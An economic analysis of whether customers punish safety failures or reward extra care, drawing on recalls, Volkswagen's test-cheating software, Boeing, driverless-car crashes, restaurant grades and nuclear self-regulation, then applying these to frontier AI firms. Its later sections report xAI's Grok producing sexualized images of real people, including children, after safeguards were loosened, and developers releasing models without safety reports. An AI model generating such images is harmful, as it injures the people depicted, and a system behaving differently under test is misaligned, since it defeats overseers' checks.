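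Drug recalls show that a fall in share prices does not always mean a loss of customers. Shortly before Congress tightened drug testing in 1962, several companies withdrew drugs with dangerous side effects, and share prices fell across the industry. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, found that sales of other drugs did not change. European drug makers that did little business in the United States kept their value, and when companies recalled drugs in the 1970s and 1980s, only the company responsible lost value. Dranove and Olsen conclude that share prices fell in the early 1960s because investors expected stricter testing rules to be costly.

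Companies behave as if bad publicity matters, whatever the true size of the penalty. Researchers found that 73% of 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 came in clusters, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, and between seven and eight more recalls followed the first over the next 34 days. The researchers concluded that carmakers delay recalls to avoid being the first in the news. An AI developer with an embarrassing test result would have the same reason to wait until a rival had published one.

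### Lead paint and the Christmas of 2007

The 2007 toy recalls offer better evidence, because Freedman and colleagues had sales figures. American regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 in 2006. (The 2012 journal version of *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* gives the count as 212.) Most of the toy recalls concerned lead, and almost all the toys came from China. Stores removed recalled toys from sale immediately, and 78% of those toys had already stopped selling. Any fall in sales therefore came from parents avoiding other toys they thought might also be dangerous.

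Freedman and colleagues tracked monthly sales of toys for babies and young children from January 2005 to December 2007, and compared the Christmas seasons. When a manufacturer had recalled one type of toy, such as toy vehicles, its sales of that type were about 30% lower than otherwise expected. Sales of its other types of toys were not hurt, and even did better than those of manufacturers with no recalls. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% fewer toys than in 2005.

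Mattel, the largest manufacturer, had 12 recalls, including some of the most widely reported of 2007, but by one measure it gained market share while careful competitors lost it. After adjusting for how well each company had been selling earlier in the year, total sales of these toys fell by 25% between the Christmas seasons of 2006 and 2007, while Mattel's fell by 18%. If Mattel had started with 30% of the market, falls of that size would have raised its share to about 33%.

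Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that Mattel's range of toys protected it, because parents who avoided one type could buy another from Mattel, perhaps without knowing who made it. RC2, which recalled its Thomas the Tank Engine trains, depended heavily on toy vehicles, and its sales fell more sharply than the market as a whole. Tomy, which had recalled nothing, also depended on toy vehicles and did worse than the market.

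This matters for AI because the largest developers differ so much in what they sell. After a safety failure in one Gemini feature, Google could still keep the same customers in its other products, whereas Anthropic has fewer other products to rely on.

The effect of a recall on sales depended heavily on how much news coverage it received. Freedman and colleagues counted the articles that appeared in the 30 days after each recall. They found no effect on sales when there were fewer than ten. When there were more than 100, their estimates imply that sales of the affected type of toy fell by about 35%, or by about half if the recall concerned lead. But Mattel issued every recall that received more than 100 articles, so those estimates may partly reflect something particular to Mattel.

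The industry-wide loss is less certain than the loss on recalled types of toy, because there was no comparison group of similar toys unaffected by the scare. The American economy was also entering a recession in December 2007. But other evidence suggests the recalls contributed. Book sales held steady, video game sales grew strongly, and in October a third of adults had told pollsters that the recalls would make them buy fewer toys. The data end at Christmas 2007, so they don't show how long any loss lasted.

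### Volkswagen's fraud and other German cars

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen deliberately cheated on a safety test, so its case is closer to that of an AI developer misreporting its results than a crash or a faulty toy would be. The pollution also harmed the public far more than the drivers.

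Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers' sales in the United States. They compared the change in these carmakers' sales with the change for non-German makers, and used a statistical model of how buyers choose between cars. Buyers behaved as if a car from one of the other German makers had become worth $2,057 less on average. These makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal.

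Such a comparison can exaggerate the damage if buyers switched from one group to the other, but a model of how buyers choose among all the cars on sale is less prone to this error. Still, an effect this large on companies outside the scandal is surprising, and AI customers may not react as strongly.

Volkswagen's own drop in sales is harder to interpret because the company stopped selling new diesel cars in the United States as soon as the scandal broke. Part of the drop came from customers who could no longer buy the cars they wanted.

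Buyers who distrusted other German cars may have had good reason. In 2020 Daimler, which then made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions. In Tirole's terms, outsiders who could not see each company's conduct had judged German carmakers as a group by Volkswagen's.

In these cases, customers also decided what else to distrust based on what they thought had gone wrong. Parents blamed toys in general when the cause was a common way of making them, car buyers grew wary of cars of a similar size, and after the Volkswagen scandal customers judged carmakers by nationality. If a Chinese open-weight model caused a serious accident, customers might turn against Chinese developers, open-weight models or AI as a whole, and each reaction would change market shares differently.

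| Case | Firm at fault | Direct rivals | Wider industry | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes | Little or no fall in demand before 1978 and weak signs of one later; share price down 2.7% | Share prices did better the more their markets overlapped | Share prices fell, apart from any gain from switching | Share-price studies cover only days |
| Car recalls, 1975–1981 | Share price down 2.48% by Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate, 0.31% by that of Hoffer and colleagues | No gain found | Jarrell and Peltzman found a loss; Hoffer and colleagues found none | Almost gone after ten days, according to Marcus and Bromiley |
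| Drug recalls, early 1960s | Share price fell | No change in sales of other drugs | Share prices fell, probably because investors expected regulation | Later recalls hurt only the maker |
| Toy recalls, 2007 | Recalled types down about 30% | No gain: makers without recalls sold about 25% less | Market down 25% after adjustment | At least one Christmas |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Unclear, because diesel sales stopped | Non-German makers served as the comparison | Other German makers' sales down 34.6% | Measured over a year |

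### Why airlines kept buying from Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes partly to flight-control software that could push the nose down based on readings from one faulty sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019, and US regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

Boeing's share of the airliners delivered by it and Airbus, its only large rival, fell from 50% in 2018 to 31% in 2019, mostly because the grounding of the 737 MAX prevented Boeing from handing over planes that airlines had already ordered. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 to 380, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. Airbus delivered only 63 more planes than the year before and Boeing 426 fewer, so Airbus could have replaced few of the missing planes that year.

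An airline that wanted to leave Boeing could not have switched to Airbus quickly. Airbus ended 2019 with about 7,500 unfilled orders, almost nine years of work at that year's pace, and a new customer would have had to wait behind them. Switching would also have meant retraining pilots and mechanics and buying different spare parts, which is especially costly for an airline such as Southwest that flies only 737s. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways even signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them.

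Airlines canceled hundreds of Boeing 737 MAX orders in 2020, but the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel by then, and many airlines would have wanted fewer new planes from any manufacturer.

AI customers can usually leave much faster than airlines can, since a rival with enough computing power can serve them the same day and many businesses already pay more than one developer. The closest match to Southwest is a company that has built one developer's model into its own software and would have to rewrite and retest that software to switch. Boeing's experience suggests that such a company might complain after a failure and still renew its contract.

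### Did riders or regulators stop the driverless cars?

Driverless car accidents are the closest precedent for a safety failure by an AI developer. Driverless car companies also train AI systems and decide how much to test them before releasing them, and an accident can hurt people who never chose to use the product.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself while the human operator behind the wheel watched a video. American accident investigators later found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking when the computer was driving, and criticised the company's safety culture. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days, and Uber halted them elsewhere. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, and sold its loss-making self-driving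 division to a competitor, Aurora, two years later.

Uber's customers had little part in this. The driverless programme was still a test and sold almost nothing, and Uber's ordinary taxi business kept growing in 2018. Riders who disapproved could have switched to Lyft, but there is no sign that many did because of the crash.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had paying passengers. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the department's claim that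 it had at first failed to disclose the dragging.

Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country. Its later fines, including one for a false report to federal investigators, came to little more than $2 million. Losing its permits cost it far more, because it could no longer sell driverless rides in its main market. SB 53 lets California fine a frontier developer, but the state could not take away a permit as it did with Cruise, because the law requires none.

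Customers had not left Cruise before the suspension, and some were ready to come back. In August 2024, Uber agreed to offer rides in Cruise cars through its app. But General Motors stopped funding the service that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. A rival therefore helped end the service, but only after regulators had kept Cruise out of the market long enough for it to fall behind.

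Cruise's rival Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than half a million by November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) gives the later figure. It also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also opened in new cities and added cars, and after October 2023 riders in San Francisco had no Cruise cars to choose instead, so its growth doesn't show that riders rewarded the safer company.

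On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week after the ban. It is too early to know whether riders will use Waymo less.

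California restricted Waymo only on the kind of road where the problem arose, but took every driverless Cruise car out of service. The Cruise crash left a woman seriously injured, which may explain much of the difference. The department's complaint that Cruise had misrepresented information probably mattered too, since a regulator that doubts a company's reports has little basis for letting it keep operating under restrictions.

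Regulators took the weaker companies' cars off the road, and the companies' owners decided when to stop funding them. Riders might also have left on their own, but California acted within three weeks of the Cruise crash, before anyone could see whether they would. A chatbot developer in the United States needs no permit to open for business, so after a comparable failure its customers would have much more time to decide whether to leave.

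## Have firms that were safer than their industry gained customers?

A company can also try to attract customers by taking more care than its rivals before anything goes wrong. Carmakers have tried this since the 1950s, with modest results. Ford's market share barely changed when it advertised safety in 1956, and Volvo, probably the best-known maker of safe cars, has stayed small. Restaurants in Los Angeles with good hygiene began to earn more from it only when the county started grading them and most had to post the grade in the window.

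### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

In September 1955 Ford launched its new models with a set of safety features called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash. Buyers could add padding inside the car for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety and sent dealers photographs comparing crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets.

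By late January 1956 Chevrolet was pulling ahead, and Ford's managers ordered a return to advertising style and performance. The usual lesson is that "Safety doesn't sell," which is what many in the industry concluded, according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

The sales figures don't support that conclusion. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, puts Ford's share of new-car registrations at 27.6% in 1955 and 28.4% in 1956. General Motors, which makes Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. Ford sold fewer cars, but so did the industry as a whole. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence of a calamity, since Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

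Ronan also argues that safety did sell, which is harder to accept. Ford's share of registrations rose from about 27% in early 1956, before its new advertisements appeared, to about 28.5% by the end of the model year, when it had stopped mentioning safety. Its share reached 30.4% in 1957, when it had a redesigned car and no safety campaign. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than expected, but the company had expected a terrible year because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own.

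Buyers' orders are better evidence that people wanted the equipment. Ronan reports that 45% of those who bought a 1956 Ford paid for padding. Only 25% had ordered automatic transmission in its first year and 4% power steering, but both cost far more than the $16 padding. Estimates of how many ordered seat belts range from 11% to about 14%, and Ford could not get enough belts to meet demand. Its suppliers had been making about 50 buckles a month, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. In 1949 Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars without seriously trying to explain them. A year later it found that owners had used only 1,000.

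Buyers who paid for padding did not necessarily choose a Ford to get it. In a company questionnaire, 14% of buyers gave safety as their main reason for choosing the car. If the same was true of all Ford's customers, those who bought mainly for safety made up about 4% of the whole market. If one in five of them had switched from another make, that would have been enough to produce the 0.8-point rise in Ford's share, but nobody knows how many did.

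General Motors may have helped to end Ford's safety campaign. According to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose account Ronan repeats, GM executives pressed former colleagues at Ford to stop because they thought talk of crashes discouraged people from driving. If they were right, safety advertising could make the whole industry lose customers without changing any firm's market share.

### Volvo's small market

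Volvo began fitting three-point seat belts in 1959. It then waived its patent rights so that everybody could benefit, according to Volvo Cars' *Iconic cars*, which meant that drivers did not have to buy a Volvo to get the belt. An AI developer gives up a similar advantage when it publishes a new safeguard that its rivals can copy.

Volvo sold about 57,000 cars in the United States in 2014, roughly 0.35% of the 16.5 million cars and light trucks that Americans bought. Fortune (2015) reported that Volvo's sales had fallen by almost 8% in a growing market and that Subaru outsold it ten to one. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Volvo Can’t Win in the American Market* (2014) put BMW and Mercedes at more than 25,000 cars a month, against fewer than 5,000 for Volvo in most months. Volvo had a larger share of the premium market, with 5.2% of American retail registrations in the first eight months of 2011, according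 to S&P Global.

Volvo's small share of the market has not been a reliably profitable niche. Ford bought the company for $6.45 billion in 2000 and sold it for $1.8 billion after the financial crisis. In 2024 Volvo told investors that safety was its "superpower" while its profit margins were weak and its share price was at a record low, according to Fortune (2024). Old models, the financial crisis and slow demand for electric cars all hurt Volvo, so these figures do not show that safety held it back. It might have sold even fewer cars without its reputation for safety, but that reputation, built over decades, was not enough to win a large share.

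A company's good safety record can also come from having careful customers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get air bags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. This suggests that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster. A brand that attracts cautious drivers could therefore have fewer deaths even if its cars were no safer than others. Similarly, an AI developer whose reputation attracts careful businesses might report fewer incidents than a rival with an equally safe model.

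### How buyers came to want air bags

Air bags are the best case for the view that buyers will pay for safety. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) concluded that carmakers offered air bags because customers were willing to pay for them. Customers became more willing as they heard from friends and the media how air bags had worked in real crashes.

In March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a hilltop in Virginia at a combined speed of 70 miles an hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, though one was not wearing a seat belt. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes the crash as the first recorded collision in which an air bag protected each driver.

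Regulation also helped spread air bags. By the 1990 model year, American rules required new cars to have either air bags or self-fastening belts in the front seats. Carmakers could have chosen the belts, which were cheaper, so buyers' preferences also help explain why more than half of new cars sold in 1992 had at least one air bag. By then an air bag gave a carmaker little advantage, though it might lose customers without one.

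Drivers learned about air bags from crash survivors who knew an air bag had saved them, but when a safeguard stops someone from building a weapon with AI, the people who would have been harmed don't know it protected them.

### Crash ratings and restaurant grades

Even a safety feature that buyers can see may not work. In 1956 Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt, and two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and three other makes offered as options. Shoppers could see that both a Ford and a Chevrolet had belts, but not whether the belts would hold in a crash.

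Crash ratings solve this problem. An outside body crashes new cars and publishes scores that buyers can compare. When Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, released its first results in 1997, the Rover 100 received one star for protecting adults. Rover stopped making the car within about a year. The design dated from 1980 and was already near the end of its life, so the case is suggestive at best. But the rating gave buyers a reason to avoid the car that did not depend on deaths in real crashes.

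Restaurant grades provide much better evidence, because economists could compare sales before and after grading began. Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurants without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A.

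Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* combined the inspection scores with quarterly revenue from the sales-tax records of more than 13,000 restaurants. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first grade served as a comparison group. Cities within the county also made posting compulsory on different dates. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. With compulsory posting, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

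The gain was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, but it changed market share only slightly. If two restaurants each took in $260,000 a year and one then got an A and the other a B, the A restaurant's share of their combined revenue would rise from 50% to 51.2%. Price and food presumably still mattered more to most customers.

Where posting grade cards was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained only 3.3%, and the effects of the different grades were too close to tell apart. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers thought a restaurant with no card was still waiting for its inspection. A restaurant with a B could therefore hide its card and pass for one with an A. This fits the experiments of Jin, Luca and Martin, in which many people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

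The grades were not a perfect measure of hygiene. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point short of an A. An AI auditor might also be tempted to overlook faults if its report could drive away a developer's customers, especially if the developer were paying for the audit.

Economists also disagree about whether the cards made anyone healthier. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that they reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the data and found that a severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that admissions were already falling as it ended. The original method also detected the same apparent effect in nearby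 counties that had not changed their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but found it insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) continued the dispute in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The rest of Southern California seems the fairer comparison because the outbreak affected it too, so the claim of a 20% reduction is doubtful.

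Nobody in this exchange re-examined the revenue result, so it is still good evidence that customers respond to a clear grade, though not that the grade measured what mattered to their health.

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name instead of earning it. Posted grades still improved hygiene scores significantly, so a brand name was not a substitute for a grade.

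### Responsible Care and members who marked their own work

Companies can also try to earn trust together by writing a safety code for their industry. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, with no outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

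King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and allowed for each plant's size and line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and they improved no faster. In some models the members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies.

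The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the members did make progress. But only non-members sped up their cuts after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to companies outside it.

They also warn that a code can act as a "smoke screen". If careful and careless companies can all claim membership, customers learn little from it, and the careful companies get no reward for doing more. The Seoul commitments on AI carry a similar risk, because buyers can see from a signature that a developer made a promise, but not whether it kept it.

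The chemical industry later tightened its rules. Its representative told The Duke Chronicle (2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits the study with helping to bring about reform. In it, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the conditions that self-regulation programmes need to work.

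### Why nuclear operators obeyed INPO

American nuclear operators built a stricter system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, describes how it worked in 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20, including experts on loan from other operators, spent two weeks inspecting each site. INPO's president then met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and read out every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

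Operators faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurance company could see the grades and charged top-rated sites less. It would also have considered withdrawing cover from any operator that left INPO. INPO also told the federal regulator about serious problems. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found workers asleep on the job and other failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. The regulator shut the plant, INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

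INPO's chief executive told the same commission that a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. That increase gives the same reactor 44% more electricity to sell. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none. The output and shutdown figures are INPO's own. Federal inspectors were also at work throughout, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that its dependence on industry money creates a conflict of interest.

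Nuclear operators that did well in INPO's evaluations gained from lower insurance premiums and from plants that ran for more of the year. Customers played no part in this, because INPO kept its grades from the public and households could not choose which reactor supplied their electricity.

### When did extra safety pay?

Extra care paid under fairly narrow conditions, and frontier AI developers meet only some of them.

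| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is the person protected | Drivers paid for air bags and diners for clean kitchens | True of reliability and data security, but mostly untrue of tests for help with weapons |
| An outsider compares suppliers, and buyers see the result as they choose | Hygiene affected restaurant revenue only once there were grade cards | Outsiders publish scorecards, but an ordinary user can sign up without seeing one |
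| The product is just as good in other ways | Ford had safer cars in 1956 but had hardly restyled them | Harmless requests refused and delayed releases both make the product worse for buyers |
| Rivals cannot match the improvement quickly | Volvo gave away its seat belt, and air bags became common | Rivals can copy a published method, but not a long record of keeping promises |
| If customers do not pay for the extra care, someone else does | Insurers charged the best nuclear sites less | An insurer or regulator would have to reward care that protects strangers |

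A developer doesn't need to meet every condition. INPO's members improved without pressure from customers because insurers and the regulator could penalize those that didn't. Diners could read the card and choose another restaurant, which was enough to make restaurants improve without an insurer.

A published grade could work for data security much as it did for restaurants, if businesses saw it on the page where they choose a supplier. Testing AI models for biological weapons risks mainly protects people other than the customer, so INPO is the more useful precedent there, although its members accepted inspection only after an accident had frightened the whole industry.

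## Have AI developers that tested or disclosed less lost users?

In other industries, customers punished a safety failure mainly when they heard about it, blamed one firm for it and could easily leave. All three conditions applied to Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a scandal over sexual images in January 2026, yet Grok gained users. It lost users only after xAI restricted the feature that caused the scandal. Developers that released models with late or missing safety documents had no visible gain or loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lost most of its early share, but most of that loss came before government testers reported on its models.

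### Grok's growth during the scandal

In The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, former employees say Musk pushed xAI to increase the time people spent with Grok. The company released sexual AI companions, loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. This left its safeguards weaker than those of its main rivals. OpenAI was still planning an adult mode for ChatGPT in February 2026.

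On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users soon asked Grok to undress other people, including children, in photographs. According to The Independent, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticized Musk, estimated that Grok produced more than 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

Daily downloads of the Grok app rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, according to Apptopia figures in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Grok's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January. Reuters reported the same rise as 14% to 17.8%.

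The two versions appear to differ only in which apps they count. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) gives Apptopia's January shares as 45.3% for ChatGPT, 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok, which leaves 14.3% for smaller apps. Excluding the smaller apps raises Grok's share to 15.2 ÷ 85.7, or 17.7%, almost exactly the Reuters figure. Both versions show Grok's share growing by about 27% in a month.

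Before the scandal, Grok's share had been growing by about one point a month, from 1.6% in January 2025. It rose 3.2 points in January 2026, roughly three times the usual pace, so the scandal probably added about two points. These figures do not show how many people came for the feature and how many came because the news had made them curious.

Few of the people harmed could punish xAI by quitting Grok. Apptopia estimated that 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, while the people in the images were mostly women and girls. This fits Shavell's point that buyers have little self-interested reason to avoid a product that hurts strangers.

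### What happened after the restrictions

On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon did the same. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, Social Media Today reported.

April's figure equals about 277,000 downloads a day, well below the 500,000 that Apptopia estimated for late December. The two estimates come from different firms and may not be comparable, but the gap suggests that Grok's downloads fell by more than the scandal had added.

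Downloads measure only new users, and existing Grok users did not leave as quickly. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's summary of Similarweb data, shows that visits to Grok's website kept rising until March, when they reached 326 million. By October they had fallen to 204 million, the same as a year earlier. Visits to the seven assistants Momentic tracks grew 27% over that year, so Grok's share fell.

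SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. In its filing for a stock market listing, it reported that monthly users of Grok's features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million in March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market* gives Apptopia's figure for March.

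| Measure of Grok's use | Late 2025 | January 2026 | March or April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US chatbot-app users (Apptopia) | 12.0% | 15.2% | 13.5% | not available |
| App downloads in the month (AppMagic) | not available | over 20 million | 8.3 million | not available |
| Share of web visits to seven assistants (Similarweb) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Monthly users of Grok features (SpaceX) | 89 million | not available | 117 million | not available |

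Grok's app use fell later than its downloads did. Similarweb estimated that Grok's average daily app users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Grok ranked second worldwide on this measure in January, behind ChatGPT, and fifth by April. Even so, Salience reported that its monthly app users in the United States more than doubled between June 2025 and May 2026. Grok therefore appears to have come through the scandal well if May is compared with the previous summer, but badly if it is compared with January.

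### Few people pay for Grok

Recon Analytics, a research firm, surveyed more than 260,000 American consumers and workers who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% of them paid for Grok and more than 6% paid for ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*.

A year earlier, before the scandal, 0.173% had paid for Grok, so it was already weak among paying customers and the scandal had no visible effect on paid use. Few people seem to have wanted the image tools enough to pay for them, since xAI had put them behind a paywall in January and the paying share was no higher than a year before.

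SpaceX's own numbers look better because they count only people who use Grok. SpaceX had 1.9 million paying Grok subscribers, or 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users, while roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

Businesses were also slow to adopt Grok. About 3% of Ramp's customers paid xAI. In a March survey of about 500 people by Enterprise Technology Research, about 7% said their company used Grok and planned to keep it, up from 4% a year earlier. Claude rose from 21% to 48% and Gemini from 27% to 40%. Grok's gain amounts to about 15 respondents, so it may be due to chance, but there was no sign of companies dropping Grok after January.

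### Grok in late 2026

xAI's newest product has done better. In August 2026 it launched Grok Bot, an agent that can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices for its user. By early October Grok Bot had 800,000 paying weekly users, twice as many as in September, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*. SpaceX's president said that businesses were the fastest-growing group. Musk wrote that the cost of serving these users had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", so some of the growth may depend on prices that xAI cannot keep.

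That is still small compared with the largest rivals. Meta said in October that its agent, Muse, had attracted 10 million users since September, though it did not say how many paid. SpaceX's AI division earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but mostly by renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* describes Grok as "overshadowed" by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

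### Why Grok fell back

The loss of a popular feature fits the timing of the fall in downloads better than any other explanation. Downloads rose sharply when anyone could use the image tools for free and fell after xAI restricted them. But the feature never disappeared completely. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized fake images of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The same month, two former xAI employees estimated that sexual material and adult role-play made up well over half of Grok's traffic, according to a report quoted by Gruber (2026). Perhaps most of the people who left were casual visitors, and those who wanted adult material stayed.

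Damage to Grok's reputation is harder to find in the figures. Web visits kept rising for two months after January, when coverage was heaviest and use should have fallen if disgust had driven many people away. Perplexity, another small assistant, had no comparable scandal, yet its web visits fell by 43% between April and October while Grok's fell by 27%. Grok's reputation may still have kept potential customers from signing up, which user counts can't show.

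Weaker models probably explain more of Grok's long-term position. Grok 4.20, xAI's leading model in the spring, solved 76.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each solved almost 89%. In March, after several senior engineers had left, Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around". Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed. Weaker models would also explain why so few people paid for Grok before the scandal.

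Grok's place inside X, Musk's social network, gave it some protection against losing users. According to Social Media Today, X had about 550 million monthly users in March, up from 520 million in December. At a constant ratio of Grok users to X users, that growth would have added only about 5 million of Grok's 28 million extra users. The rest started using Grok while the scandal was in the news or soon after. Users made and shared many of the images on X, which also advertised Grok.

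Claude's rapid growth that spring reduced the share of every other assistant, but it accounts for only part of Grok's decline. Without Claude in the total, Grok's share of web visits still fell from 3.6% in January to 2.2% in October.

Most likely, weak safeguards won xAI a burst of users, most of them non-paying, and it could not keep enough of them once it restricted the tools. Government action and public pressure led to those restrictions, so Grok's customers played little part in disciplining xAI.

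### Models released without safety documents

In 2025, several developers released important models without a system card, an omission much easier to overlook than Grok's images.

Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model cutting-edge. Months after launching Grok 3 in February, xAI had still not published a safety report for it. xAI also released Grok 4 without one in July, then published a model card in August.

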